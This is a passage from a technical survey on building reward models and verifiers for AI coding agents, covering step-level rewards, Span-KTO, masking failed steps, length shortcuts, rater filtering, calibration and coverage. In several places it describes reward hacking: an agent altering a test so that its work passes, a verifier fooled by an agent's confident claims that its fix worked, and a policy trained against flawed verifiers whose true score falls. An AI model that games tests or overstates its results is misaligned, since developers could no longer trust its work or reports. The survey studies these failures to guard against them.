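Here π_old is the policy that produced the runs. The probability of a run's actions is the product of the probabilities of each action, so the step rewards add up to the run's reward. For example, if β = 0.05 and the log-ratios for three steps are 4, −2 and 6, the step rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and the run's reward is 0.4.

The label on a run constrains only this total, so rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 would fit the label equally well. Training separates useful steps from useless ones by how often they appear in good and bad runs, so an action that is equally common in both should end up with a reward near zero. If the sampled successes share a useless habit, that habit gets credit too. A task contributes no pairs when all eight attempts have the same outcome, so the step rewards come only from tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

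Liu and colleagues put the step rewards and the result of the whole run on a common scale, then add them together. This raised the success rate from 77.4% with run results alone to 86.5% in online shopping, and from 86.3% to 91.7% in a box-pushing puzzle. In a single test on shopping, giving every token its own reward led to a lower success rate (82.0%) than giving each step its own reward (89.1%).

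Xia and colleagues measure the value of each point in a run with a tree search:

1. Starting from the request, follow the most promising branch, with a bonus for branches that the search has rarely visited.
2. Sample several possible next actions.
3. Let the agent finish the task several times after each action, and average the results.
4. Use these averages to update the values of all earlier points on the branch.

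A reward model then learns to predict the measured values by minimising the squared error. Before training, the researchers discard points that the search visited too few times. Because the search visits promising branches most often, this filter probably removes many of the worst situations, which a reward model may still have to score later.

Xia and colleagues also built a reward model with the same log-ratio formula that Liu and colleagues use, but trained it once on 16 complete runs per task. An eight-billion-parameter agent then attempted tasks from nine environments, and each reward model picked the best of five attempts. The average scores were:

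| How the agent's attempt was picked | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt, no selection | 52.7 |
| Untrained language model as judge | 52.1 |
| Step rewards inferred from whole runs | 54.7 |
| Step values measured by tree search | 61.5 |

Measured values were clearly better here, but the result isn't conclusive, because the tree search may also have used more attempts per task, and Liu and colleagues keep updating their reward model as the agent changes.

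Tree search takes a lot of compute and needs an environment that the developer can restore to any earlier point. Its values are also only as reliable as the final check. Suppose the search continues run B of the leap-year task five times from the point just after the agent changed the test. Every continuation passes the project's tests, so that point gets the maximum value of 1. If only three of five continuations pass after the agent opens the date code to look for the real fault, that point gets 0.6. The reward model would then learn that tampering is the better step. A whole-run label would also give B undeserved credit, but would spread it over all seven steps.

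Tool output mattered little to this reward model. Removing it from the input lowered the average only from 61.5 to 61.2. Removing the agent's reasoning as well lowered it to 58.3. Most of these environments are text games, simulated homes and simple tools, where an action's result is easy to guess. A reward model for coding probably needs to see the test results.

### Responses that users approve or reject

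In Span-KTO, the method from *The Verification Horizon*, the agent learns from the approvals and rejections in users' replies. A span is an unbroken part of a conversation with one label. It corresponds to the agent's complete response to one request, so it is close to a segment.

The method builds on KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from single replies marked good or bad, so a rejected response needs no approved partner. The reward of a span S is the total change in log-probability over its tokens:

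r(S) = Σ ln(π(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text))

Without a second response to compare it with, the method needs a reference point that separates high rewards from low ones. It uses z, a running average of span rewards, which it updates after every batch:

z ← α × z + (1 − α) × (average span reward in the batch)

The constant α controls how slowly the average changes. The loss for each span then depends on its distance from the reference point, a = r(S) − z:

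approved span: loss = −λ_w × σ(β × a)

rejected span: loss = −λ_l × σ(−β × a)

The constants λ_w and λ_l set the weights of approved and rejected spans, respectively. Training raises approved spans above the running average and lowers rejected spans below it. This loss excludes neutral responses. The model learns to imitate them instead, which helps preserve its general ability.

Suppose z is 20 and a span has a reward of 60, so a is 40. With β = 0.01 and both weights at 1, the loss is −0.60 if the user approved the response and −0.40 if the user rejected it. Training would have to lower the rejected span's reward to −20 to bring its loss down to −0.60. The rewards are this large, and β has to be this small, because each reward adds up changes over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

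DPO updates the policy most when the policy is confident in the wrong order. Span-KTO's update is proportional to σ(βa) × (1 − σ(βa)), which falls from 0.25 at the reference point to 0.018 when βa is 4 or −4, so a label that strongly contradicts the policy has little effect. This limits the damage from a user's unfair complaint, but the policy also learns more slowly from its own confident mistakes.

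The Qwen Team compared Span-KTO with ordinary imitation of all the responses, including the rejected ones. On SWE-bench Verified, Span-KTO solved 59.8% of tasks and imitation solved 54.2%. On an internal coding benchmark, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%. These results come from the best saved version of each model, so they somewhat overstate how well both methods perform. On tasks that the agents failed, a judge rated the Span-KTO agent 34.5% higher for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication.

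In this method, which responses are selected depends on whether users react to them. Only responses that users approve or reject count as preferences, and most of these are rejections. The Qwen Team tried giving rejections less weight to compensate, but equal weight worked best. The last response in a conversation also goes unlabeled because no user message follows it. These responses make up about 23% of the team's data and include both finished work that satisfied the user and attempts that made the user give up.

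### What failed work is worth

A simpler way to use the same labels is to keep imitating every response but give rejected ones less weight. The Qwen Team tried several weights and averaged the results over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Weight on rejected responses | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary imitation) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |

Discarding rejected responses lowered the score by 4.6 points, while reducing their weight slightly, to 0.8, raised it by 2.6. The exact figure of 0.8 deserves some caution because the scores don't change smoothly with the weight. The team's usual setting also raises the weight of approved responses to 1.2, which may explain part of the gain. Dropping whole conversations that failed or that the user abandoned brought no significant improvement either.

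This is probably because a rejected response contains a lot of good work. A user may reject a page because one button is missing, even though the agent found the right files and wrote most of the code correctly. Discarding the response removes all of that work. It may also remove the harder requests, because those are the ones agents make mistakes on.

In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tested filtering by single steps. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label each step of 5,000 failed coding runs, then masked the harmful ones. The student model did not learn to produce those steps, but it still read them and learned from what the agent did next, including any recovery. The labelling cost $660, or about 13 cents per run.

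| Runs that the student imitated | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |
| The same runs, harmful steps masked in all of them | 29.4% |

The student learned most of what it did even when trained only on failed runs, because those runs came from a much stronger agent. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post on the same work, reports that in 20 failed runs read by hand, at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction.

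The gain from masking is small but probably real. Slinko and colleagues measured an improvement of 1.3 points over training on successful runs alone (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), even though Claude's labels were poor. Among steps that people had also labelled, Claude identified only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it labelled harmful were not harmful. Those false positives may explain why also masking steps in successful runs made the result worse.

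*SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a filter that takes less compute because it needs no judge. It searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the actions that caused them. It keeps actions that reproduce a bug or run the tests, since these are often meant to reveal errors. The filter added more than two points.

The two main experiments had opposite results, but they differed in what they removed and what remained. Removing failed runs helped Slinko and colleagues, who still had 5,000 successful runs of similar tasks. The runs they removed had failed a test of the final result. Removing rejected responses hurt the Qwen Team, because many of those responses were probably useful work that needed a correction, and explicit approvals were too rare to replace them. Developers with plenty of comparable successful runs can therefore drop whole failed runs, but those without them should try to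 remove only the bad steps.

Masking could also improve DPO on whole runs. A developer could mask the good steps of a rejected run, so that training makes only the harmful steps less likely. This is still a guess, because Slinko and colleagues and *SWE-Lego* tested masks only with imitation. A reward model needs examples of failure in any case, because it can't learn from good work alone to give bad work a low score.

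### Choosing a unit

Whole runs are the best choice for a reward model that will pick among finished attempts, since it has to score complete runs. They also suit qualities that can't be judged from a single step, such as total cost or whether the closing message matches what the agent did. When people supply the labels, they agree far more often on whether a run succeeded than on which step made it fail. However, good steps in failed runs count as bad, so the developer needs many pairs and should keep the two runs in each pair similar in length.

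Segments suit conversations with several requests. If a user approves the first response and rejects the second, a single label on the whole conversation would be wrong about one of them. Segments are also the natural unit for Span-KTO and for logs where each task was attempted only once.

Comparing short continuations from the same history is better for mistakes that happen at one identifiable point, such as an unsafe action. The developer must be able to restore the environment, and the continuations must be long enough to show the consequences. Deleting a shared file, for example, may look efficient for several steps before anything fails.

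Training on single actions suits tasks where expert runs cover the important situations and there is usually one right action, such as filling in a form or calling a tool with known inputs. For open-ended coding, a developer should first check a sample of the rejected actions by hand to see how many are worse than the expert's. If many are just as good, segments of several steps are safer, because more of each approach's results are visible by the end of a segment.

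## How selection changes the fitted reward model

The examples in this section use reward models with one or two weights, which are simple enough to solve by hand. Real reward models have billions of weights but minimise the same losses, so a selection rule that distorts the small model can distort the large one too.

### When selection does no harm

With enough data, a selection rule leaves the fitted preferences unchanged under three conditions. The rule must depend only on the reward model's inputs, and not on which run won. The reward model's formula must be able to represent the true preferences. The selected pairs must include every contrast that matters.

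Suppose raters prefer a short correct run to a long wrong one 88% of the time. In 1,000 such pairs, the correct run wins about 880. If the developer keeps a random 100 of those pairs, the correct run wins about 88 of them. The reward model is then trained on fewer of these comparisons but still learns the same 88% win rate.

Suppose the rule keeps every pair that the longer run won and half of those that the shorter run won. That leaves 440 wins for the short correct run and 120 for the long wrong one, so the reward model learns that the short correct run wins 79% of the time. Selecting sessions because the user wrote again distorts the reward model in a similar way, since the chance of a follow-up depends on how well the agent did.

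If the reward model's formula is too simple, the selection of pairs can distort what it learns even when the selection rule ignores which transcript won. For example, running the tests once might be worth 1 point, while running them five times or not at all is worth 0. A reward model that can only add a fixed amount for each test run would learn a weight of +1 from pairs that compare zero runs with one, and so would favour testing. From pairs that compare one run with five, it would learn a weight of −0.25 and penalise testing.

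Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe similar conditions in the language of causal inference. One condition is that no hidden factor affects both what people compare and how they judge it. Medical expertise can break this condition, because experts ask a chatbot more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. They simulated this problem with chat data in which one group judged helpfulness and another judged harmlessness. When each group had labelled only its own kind of prompt, reward models predicted each group's verdicts on the other group's prompts with less than 55% accuracy, even though the models received the group's goal as input.

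The same could happen with the Qwen Team's conversations, in which senior engineers both wrote the requests and judged the work.

### A shortcut that fits every pair

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't what the developer wants to reward. Take a reward model with two features:

reward = w₁ × correct + w₂ × long

Each feature is 1 if it applies to the run and 0 otherwise. Suppose raters care only about correctness, so the true weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. They then prefer a correct run to a wrong one σ(2) = 88% of the time, regardless of their lengths.

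If the developer selects only pairs that compare a long correct run with a short wrong one, the score difference is always w₁ + w₂. The data show that this sum is 2, but not how to divide it:

| w₁ | w₂ | Long correct run beats short wrong run | Short correct run beats long wrong run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three rows fit the selected pairs equally well. A million more pairs of the same kind would make the 88% estimate more precise but still wouldn't help us tell which row is right.

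The training method then determines which weights the model ends up with. If both weights start at zero, every update changes them by the same amount, so training ends at the even split in the middle row. If the length feature is 2 instead of 1 for a long run, each update changes the length weight twice as much as the correctness weight. Training then ends at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.8, and the model gives the short correct run only a 23% chance of being preferred to the long wrong one. A language model may likewise rely more on length when length is easier to detect than correctness.

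In coding data the shortcut may be reversed, because failing agents often keep trying for longer. Pairs of short successes and long failures determine only w₁ − w₂, so the reward model may learn to prefer short runs.

#### Pairs that remove the shortcut

In a length-matched pair, both runs are long or both are short, so the score difference is w₁. If raters prefer the correct run in 88% of these pairs, w₁ must be 2. The original pairs show that w₁ + w₂ is 2, so w₂ must be 0.

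Other kinds of pair also work. The table shows the standard error of the weight on correctness, estimated from 1,000 of the original pairs and 100 extra ones. The standard error is the typical size of the error caused by limited data.

| 100 extra pairs | Score difference | Standard error of w₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One correct and one wrong run, same length | w₁ | 0.31 |
| Two equally correct runs, different lengths | w₂ | 0.22 |
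| A short correct run and a long wrong run | w₁ − w₂ | 0.16 |

The pairs in the last row help most because the two explanations make opposite predictions about them. A developer with plenty of runs should look for these pairs first.

Some pairs need to differ in length so that training can correct any bias towards long text. If every pair were matched on length, the data would contain no information about w₂, the weight on length, and a reward model could keep a bias inherited from the language model it was built from.

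In pairs of equally correct runs, the longer run should be labeled as better half the time, but only if the developer is indifferent to length. A developer who wants agents to finish quickly, as Diaz's ranking methods assume, should treat length as part of quality.

### What the research on shortcuts shows

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyses how a simplified version of DPO learns shortcuts. A shortcut can gain weight because it appears more often in chosen responses, or because it correlates with a feature that matters.

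A feature only has to appear more often in chosen runs than in rejected ones to gain weight in the first update. Suppose that in every pair the chosen run is correct and the rejected run is wrong, and that the chosen run is longer in 90% of pairs and shorter in 10%. If we count a longer chosen run as +1 and a shorter one as −1, the average difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for length, compared with 1 for correctness. If both weights start at zero, the first update gives length 80% as much weight as correctness.

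Moya and colleagues prove that in general some of this reliance on length remains however much data the developer collects from the same source. The exception is the harmless case described above, in which labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, depend only on correctness and cover every contrast. The two effects then cancel, and length gets no weight.

Labels based on tests don't meet that condition, because a success is always preferred to a failure, while the Bradley-Terry model always gives the failure some chance of being preferred. The weights can then keep growing as long as training continues. With 10% of pairs pointing the other way, very long training would eventually favour correctness, but developers usually stop much earlier, as Shum and colleagues do by going through their data once.

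#### Choosing ties

Moya and colleagues propose fixing this by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the shortcut. A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), examines which ties are worth adding. The simplest method trains a model on the ordinary pairs, uses it to score both responses in every tie, and keeps the ties with the largest score gaps, because a large gap means the model is relying on something it shouldn't.

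Under the paper's assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the gap. A tie with a gap of 2 therefore has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 0.2.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter language model on two tasks: choosing between invented hotels, and preferring safe chat replies to unsafe ones when the safe replies usually contained more emojis. They reversed the misleading correlations in the test data. With 500 ties, the method reached 92.1% accuracy on the hotel task, compared with 74.6% for ties picked at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

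For agent runs, a developer could make ties by adding harmless but useless steps to a good run, or by pairing two successes of different lengths. Both kinds of tie need checking, because a step that looks useless may have been a sensible precaution, and two runs that pass the same tests may not be equally good. Nobody appears to have tested the method on agent runs.

#### When both features matter

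Correlation between two features causes problems even when people value both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar scored chat replies for truthfulness and instruction following, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction following. They then built training sets with different degrees of correlation between the two scores.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
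| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy fell by less than two points on test data like the training data and by almost seven points on data with the correlation reversed. A developer who tests only on held-out pairs from the same source would therefore miss most of the drop in accuracy. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so the third row is close to what an ordinary sample would produce.

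An equivalent for coding agents would be correct code and an honest closing message. If nearly all the successful runs in the data end honestly and nearly all the failed ones don't, a reward model can't learn how much each quality matters. The preferences for A over B and D over C in the leap-year task would help separate the two qualities. A and B both pass the tests, C and D both fail, and only A and D end with an accurate message.

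#### Evidence beyond chat

The closest evidence to agent runs comes from simulated robots. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that standard methods improved only slightly as the number of comparisons grew, then stopped improving. It attributes this to extra comparisons reinforcing misleading features. The paper's own method, which also uses the annotator's reason for each preference, kept improving with more data. A written reason could show that a rater preferred a run for its correct fix rather than its length, though collecting a reason for every pair is expensive.

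Another option is to change the loss. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) adds a penalty for correlation between the reward and features such as length or tone. The penalty for each feature is the squared correlation times a constant, so a correlation of 0.5 in a batch adds 0.25 times the constant. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar chat data. In coding, length may be a real sign of failure, so a strong penalty could also remove useful information. The method also only works on shortcuts the developer has thought of.

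### Keeping only unanimous pairs

Suppose 70% of raters would prefer run 1 to run 2. Three independent raters all choose run 1 with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and all choose run 2 with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, run 1 wins this share of them:

0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 92.7%

Keeping only the pairs on which three independent raters agree raises the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of a 70% preference from 0.85 to 2.54. For any starting probability, requiring k independent raters to agree multiplies the log-odds by k. A Bradley-Terry score difference is the log-odds of winning, so a reward model trained on the surviving pairs learns gaps three times too wide. A majority vote among three raters raises the 70% only to 78.4%.

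Whether 92.7% is a distortion depends on why raters disagree. The filter has made the labels more accurate if run 1 really is better and 30% of verdicts are mistakes, but it has hidden a real difference of opinion if 30% of people have good reasons to prefer run 2. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025), a paper on simulated control tasks, cites realistic error rates of 5% to 38% and an observed disagreement rate of about 25%, but a disagreement rate alone can't show how much of the disagreement is error.

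Applying the same filter to every pair widens the gaps between scores but doesn't change the order of the runs. Dividing all the scores by three would restore the right probabilities if the raters were independent. But the filter also changes the mix of pairs, making close ones rarer. It keeps 73% of pairs on which raters split 90 to 10, 37% of those with a 70 to 30 split, and only 25% of those with an even split.

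Filtering only some of the pairs for rater agreement can change which runs the reward model ranks higher. For example, passing the tests and writing a clear closing message might each win 70% of comparisons when everything else is equal. If one rater labels the pairs that differ in test results, but pairs that differ in closing messages are kept only when three raters agree, the reward model learns a weight of 0.85 for tests and 2.54 for messages. It then gives a failed run with a clear message an 84% chance of beating a successful run with an unclear one, although people would be evenly split.

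A simple alternative is to keep every pair and train on each vote separately. Two votes for run 1 and one for run 2 then pull the predicted probability that a rater prefers run 1 towards two thirds. Over many pairs like the one above, the prediction settles at 70%. This also avoids discarding pairs that took hours to read.

### The ratio of successes to failures

A verifier learns from single runs, so its scores depend on how many successes and failures the developer puts in the training set. Suppose an agent's real runs include 300 successes and 600 failures. If 120 of these runs look alike to the verifier and 60 of those succeeded, the correct score for each of the 120 is 50%.

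The developer now builds a training set with 600 successes and 300 failures. There are twice as many successes as before and half as many failures, so it should contain about 120 successes and 30 failures of this kind. The verifier learns a score of 120/150 = 80%. In general:

learned odds = true odds × (training ratio / real ratio)

The ratio of successes to failures here is 2:1 in the training data and 1:2 in reality, so the model's odds of success are four times too high for every run. Multiplying all the odds by four doesn't change the order of the runs, so AUC and best-of-N should stay the same, but calibration gets worse. Training on pairs of one success and one failure from the same task avoids this problem, because the ratio within each pair is always 1:1.

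#### Shum and colleagues' ratio experiment

Shum and colleagues trained each verifier on the same number of agent runs but varied the ratio of successes to failures. They tested each verifier on runs by their two Qwen models, which solve 51.6% (Flash) and 67.0% (Max) of the test tasks on a single attempt.

| Successes to failures | Flash: AUC | Flash: best-of-32 | Max: AUC | Max: best-of-32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
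| 2:1 | 0.805 | 62.0% | 0.755 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 60.8% | 0.734 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 61.0% | 0.736 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 61.6% | 0.742 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 60.2% | 0.738 | 70.6% |

As expected, the ratio had little effect on ranking. The 2:1 ratio gave the best AUC for both models, by 0.013 to 0.016, but the other rows show no steady trend. The best-of-32 results differ by at most 12 of the 500 tasks. Shum and colleagues did not test ratios above 2:1 because they had too few successes.

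Calibration changed much more. The next table compares the measured calibration error with the error that the ratio alone should cause. The expected errors come from a separate calculation, not from Shum and colleagues. It assumes that each verifier would be perfectly calibrated at the agent's real success rate, and that its log-odds follow one bell curve for successes and another for failures. The measured AUC determines how much the curves overlap.

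| Successes to failures | Flash: measured | Flash: expected | Max: measured | Max: expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.11 | 0.121 | 0.00 |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.01 | 0.157 | 0.14 |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.14 | 0.371 | 0.28 |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.299 | 0.41 |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.35 | 0.541 | 0.51 |

The ratio seems to explain much of the pattern, especially the very large errors at 1:8 and the higher errors for Max when failures dominate. But a 2:1 ratio almost matches Max's real success rate, so the error there should be near zero, and it was 0.121. A 1:1 ratio should suit Flash, yet the error was 0.132. The ratio also can't explain why calibration was better at 1:4 than at 1:2 for both models. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of this, and repeating the training for each row several times would help test that.

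Shum and colleagues recommend 2:1 because it gave the best result on five of the six measures. The recommendation is reasonable for agents that succeed about two thirds of the time, but the result is weaker evidence for using 2:1 on a harder set of tasks where most runs fail.

The comparison of two verifiers with similar best-of-N gains is also inconclusive, because their training data differed in more than the ratio. The better-calibrated verifier was trained at a 2:1 ratio on runs from several agents and several sources of tasks, while the other was trained at 1:4 on only Claude's runs on SWE-rebench.

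#### Correcting the scores

A developer who knows the ratio of successes to failures in both the training data and the agent's real runs can correct the scores without retraining. If a verifier trained at 2:1 gives a Flash run a score of 0.80, that score is equivalent to odds of 4. Flash's real odds of success are 0.516/0.484 = 1.07, so the training odds of 2 were 1.88 times too high. Dividing 4 by 1.88 gives corrected odds of 2.13, which is a score of 0.68.

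The correction assumes that selection within each group was random. If the developer dropped the longest failures, the remaining ones no longer represent failures in general, and no single factor will correct the scores. The real ratio also differs between agents and changes as an agent improves, so a verifier corrected for Flash needs a different correction for Max.

### Scores from different tasks

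As noted earlier, pairs from within one task leave a constant in that task's scores undetermined. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Task | Successful run | Failed run | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a date | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Repair a login page | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Within each task, the predicted chance that the success beats the failure is 88%. Subtracting 2 from the date scores and adding 1 to the login scores would give 1 and −1 for both tasks without changing the predictions or the training loss.

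The original scores work well for best-of-N, which compares runs of one task, but poorly with a single cutoff for all tasks. If the developer accepts only runs that score above 0.5, they accept both date runs, including the failure, and reject both login runs, including the success. The AUC over the four runs is 0.75, because the failed date run outscores the successful login run. After the shift, the AUC is 1.

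*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should judge a reward model trained on comparisons by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and should not treat its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The network still gives each task some constant, based on its starting weights and what it learned from other tasks. These constants might be sensible, for example if the model recognises hopeless runs in general. But the loss doesn't constrain them, so a developer has to test them before using a cutoff.

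*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) works within this limit. Its method groups a coding task's runs by outcome, compares runs within each group, and fits Bradley-Terry scores to those comparisons. It recentres the scores during fitting because only their relative values matter later. A tournament schedule reduces the number of comparisons for eight runs from 28 to 20. The resulting scores can be used to rank two failures on the same task, but not to compare runs from different tasks.

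#### Why a developer may still want pairs

Ignoring the constant can be an advantage. Suppose each run's label is the share of tests it passes, and one task has unusually strict tests that lower every label by 0.3. A model trained on the labels themselves has to fit that 0.3, and might do so by scoring runs lower for their programming language or the length of the request. The 0.3 cancels out if the model is instead trained on differences between runs of the same task.

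*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mathematically compares training on individual labels with training on the differences between labels for the same prompt. Taking differences removes errors that affect every response to a prompt equally. It can also make the estimates noisier, because if two labels have independent errors of the same size, their difference has twice the variance of either one. For models that are linear in their features, the paper finds that neither approach is always better. Pairs help most when the errors shared by all runs of a task are large and the runs differ enough to show which features matter. The theory treats each response as a single action, so it doesn't cover the long chain of decisions in an agent run.

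A verifier is the natural choice when the developer needs a cutoff, for example to decide whether any of an agent's attempts is good enough to submit. Training on pairs from different tasks would also make scores comparable across tasks, but it would reintroduce differences between tasks. If most successes come from easy tasks, a reward model could rank these pairs well by recognising easy tasks.

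Subtracting each task's average score isn't a safe substitute, because even when all four runs of a task fail, at least one will usually score above that task's average.

### Runs unlike the training data

Coverage measures how well the training data represent the runs that a reward model will later score. For pairs of runs, the differences within each pair matter more than the runs themselves. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) states this as a condition on the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which requires the differences to vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction.

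In the shortcut example, the difference in every original pair is (1, 1), for correctness and length. The variation is 2 in the direction where both features rise together and 0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls, so the pairs contain no information about how to divide the weight between the two features. If 10% of pairs are length-matched, the smallest variation in any direction rises to about 0.05. If 10% instead compare a short correct run with a long wrong one, it rises to 0.2.

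A developer can run this check on logged features such as the outcome, the number of steps, the number of tests and the model that produced the run. Once the developer has put the features on a common scale, a direction with almost no variation shows which features the pairs can't separate. The check can't find shortcuts in features nobody has measured.

#### How much worse the scores can get

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage when a reward model scores runs from a different policy:

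error on new runs ≤ C × √(mean squared error on training runs)

The error on the left is the gap between the average learned reward and the average true reward. C is the coverage coefficient:

C = √(Σ (new share)² / (training share))

The sum runs over kinds of run. If the new runs have the same mix as the training runs, C is 1.

Suppose half of a new agent's runs change a database. If 10% of the training runs did so, C is √(0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1) = 1.67. If only 1% did, C is 5.0. With a typical training error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on the average error rises from 0.17 to 0.50. If the training set contained no such runs, C is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee.

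The coefficient is at most the product of two others, one for the change in tasks and one for the change in how agents respond to them. A developer can therefore examine each separately. Running a new agent on familiar tasks affects only the response coefficient, while running a familiar agent on new tasks affects mainly the task coefficient.

These limits describe the worst case, and a reward model that generalises well can do much better. Gill and colleagues' outcome predictor, for example, worked well on runs from models it had never seen. The training error in the formula is the error in absolute reward, which can't be determined from pairs. A reward model whose rewards were off by a constant on each task could rank all its training pairs correctly and still have a large absolute error.

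*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) relates coverage to the number of examples any method needs to learn the best policy. When the policy that produced the data rarely makes the best choice, a learner needs many samples to see it. If an agent finds the best approach in 1% of its runs, 100 runs have only a 63% chance of including it at least once. If the runs come from another model, that model's rate is the one that matters, which is a reason to include runs by a stronger agent.

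Tang and colleagues' formula also suggests where extra labels help most. When database runs make up 1% of the training data, halving the typical training error would lower the limit from 0.50 to 0.25, but would usually take about four times as much data. Raising the share to 10% would lower the limit to 0.17 if the training error stayed the same.

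## Testing the reward model and using it in training

A test set usually goes through the same selection as the training data. If a reward model learned to favor short runs because of that selection, favoring them will probably also count as correct on the test set. Each of the six tests below therefore changes one part of the selection.

| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
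| Held-out tasks | Best-of-N, and AUC within each task, on projects absent from training | Picks no better than random |
| Held-out policies | The same figures for each agent model absent from training | Picks worse than random on any one model |
| Random deployed runs | AUC and calibration error on runs that people have judged | AUC that could be 0.5, or a clear drop from the held-out tasks |
| Length-matched pairs | Accuracy when both runs are about equally long | Accuracy near 50%, or far below the figure for all pairs |
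| Conflict pairs | Accuracy when only the worse run has the suspected shortcut | Accuracy below 50% |
| Retraining on another selection | Share of pairs that change order | More changes than between two models trained under the same rule |

### New tasks, new models and real use

The developer should split the data by task, and preferably by project, before making any pairs. If four runs of a task go into training and four into the test set, a reward model can score well on the test runs because it learned in training that the task was easy. When AUC is calculated within each task, recognising easy tasks doesn't raise the score.

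Each held-out agent model needs its own result. In the OpenHands experiment, an average would have hidden that the success-only critic improved results on Sonnet and worsened them by a similar amount on Opus. However, with 150 usable tasks, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of four percentage points, so a gain or loss of less than about eight points could be due to chance.

For the third test, the developer picks perhaps 200 deployed runs at random and has people judge them, which takes about 67 hours at 20 minutes per run. If 140 of the runs succeed and the AUC is 0.75, its standard error is about 0.035. That is precise enough to show that the reward model does better than guessing, but not to distinguish 0.75 from 0.70. The developer must keep these runs out of training, because they are the only ones in the six tests that no selection rule has filtered. Even Wang and colleagues'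 test set of real use is filtered, since it contains only segments linked to a pull request.

### Pairs that expose a shortcut

Grouping the test pairs by how the two runs compare in length can reveal a problem that overall accuracy hides. Suppose the better run is shorter in 700 of 1,000 pairs, about equally long in 200 and longer in 100. A reward model that relies heavily on length might judge 92%, 55% and 20% of the pairs in these groups correctly. Its overall accuracy would be a respectable 77%, but it would do little better than guessing when the runs are about equally long, and it would usually be wrong when the better run is longer.

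Testing for other shortcuts requires purpose-built pairs of transcripts. The mistakes that Wang, Hu and colleagues found in judges suggest several. One pair could contain a direct answer and an answer with needless tool calls. Another could contain a run that changes approach after an error and a run that repeats the failed call exactly.

Another likely shortcut is to score a run by how confident the agent's messages sound. *R2E-Gym* trained versions of a coding verifier with parts of the input removed. When used to pick the best of 26 runs, the version with the full input reached 42.8% success, while a version that saw only the final code reached 37.6%. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because transcripts contain test results. But in one failed run that the verifier scored as a success, the passages with the most attention, a measure of which text the model draws on, were the agent's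 own statements that it had reproduced the bug and that the fix worked. A developer can test for this shortcut by swapping the closing messages of a correct run and a wrong one. If the order of their scores reverses, the messages affect the scores more than the work does.

#### Predicting what training will do

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit like this can predict the effects of training. Their models explained the decisions of access policies, programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. Software can work out exactly which features mattered to a decision, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation.

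The researchers built several flawed verifiers and gave them explanations of known quality. They measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | Verifier's final score | True final score |
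| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact quality | 0 | Same as the true score | 0.871 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |

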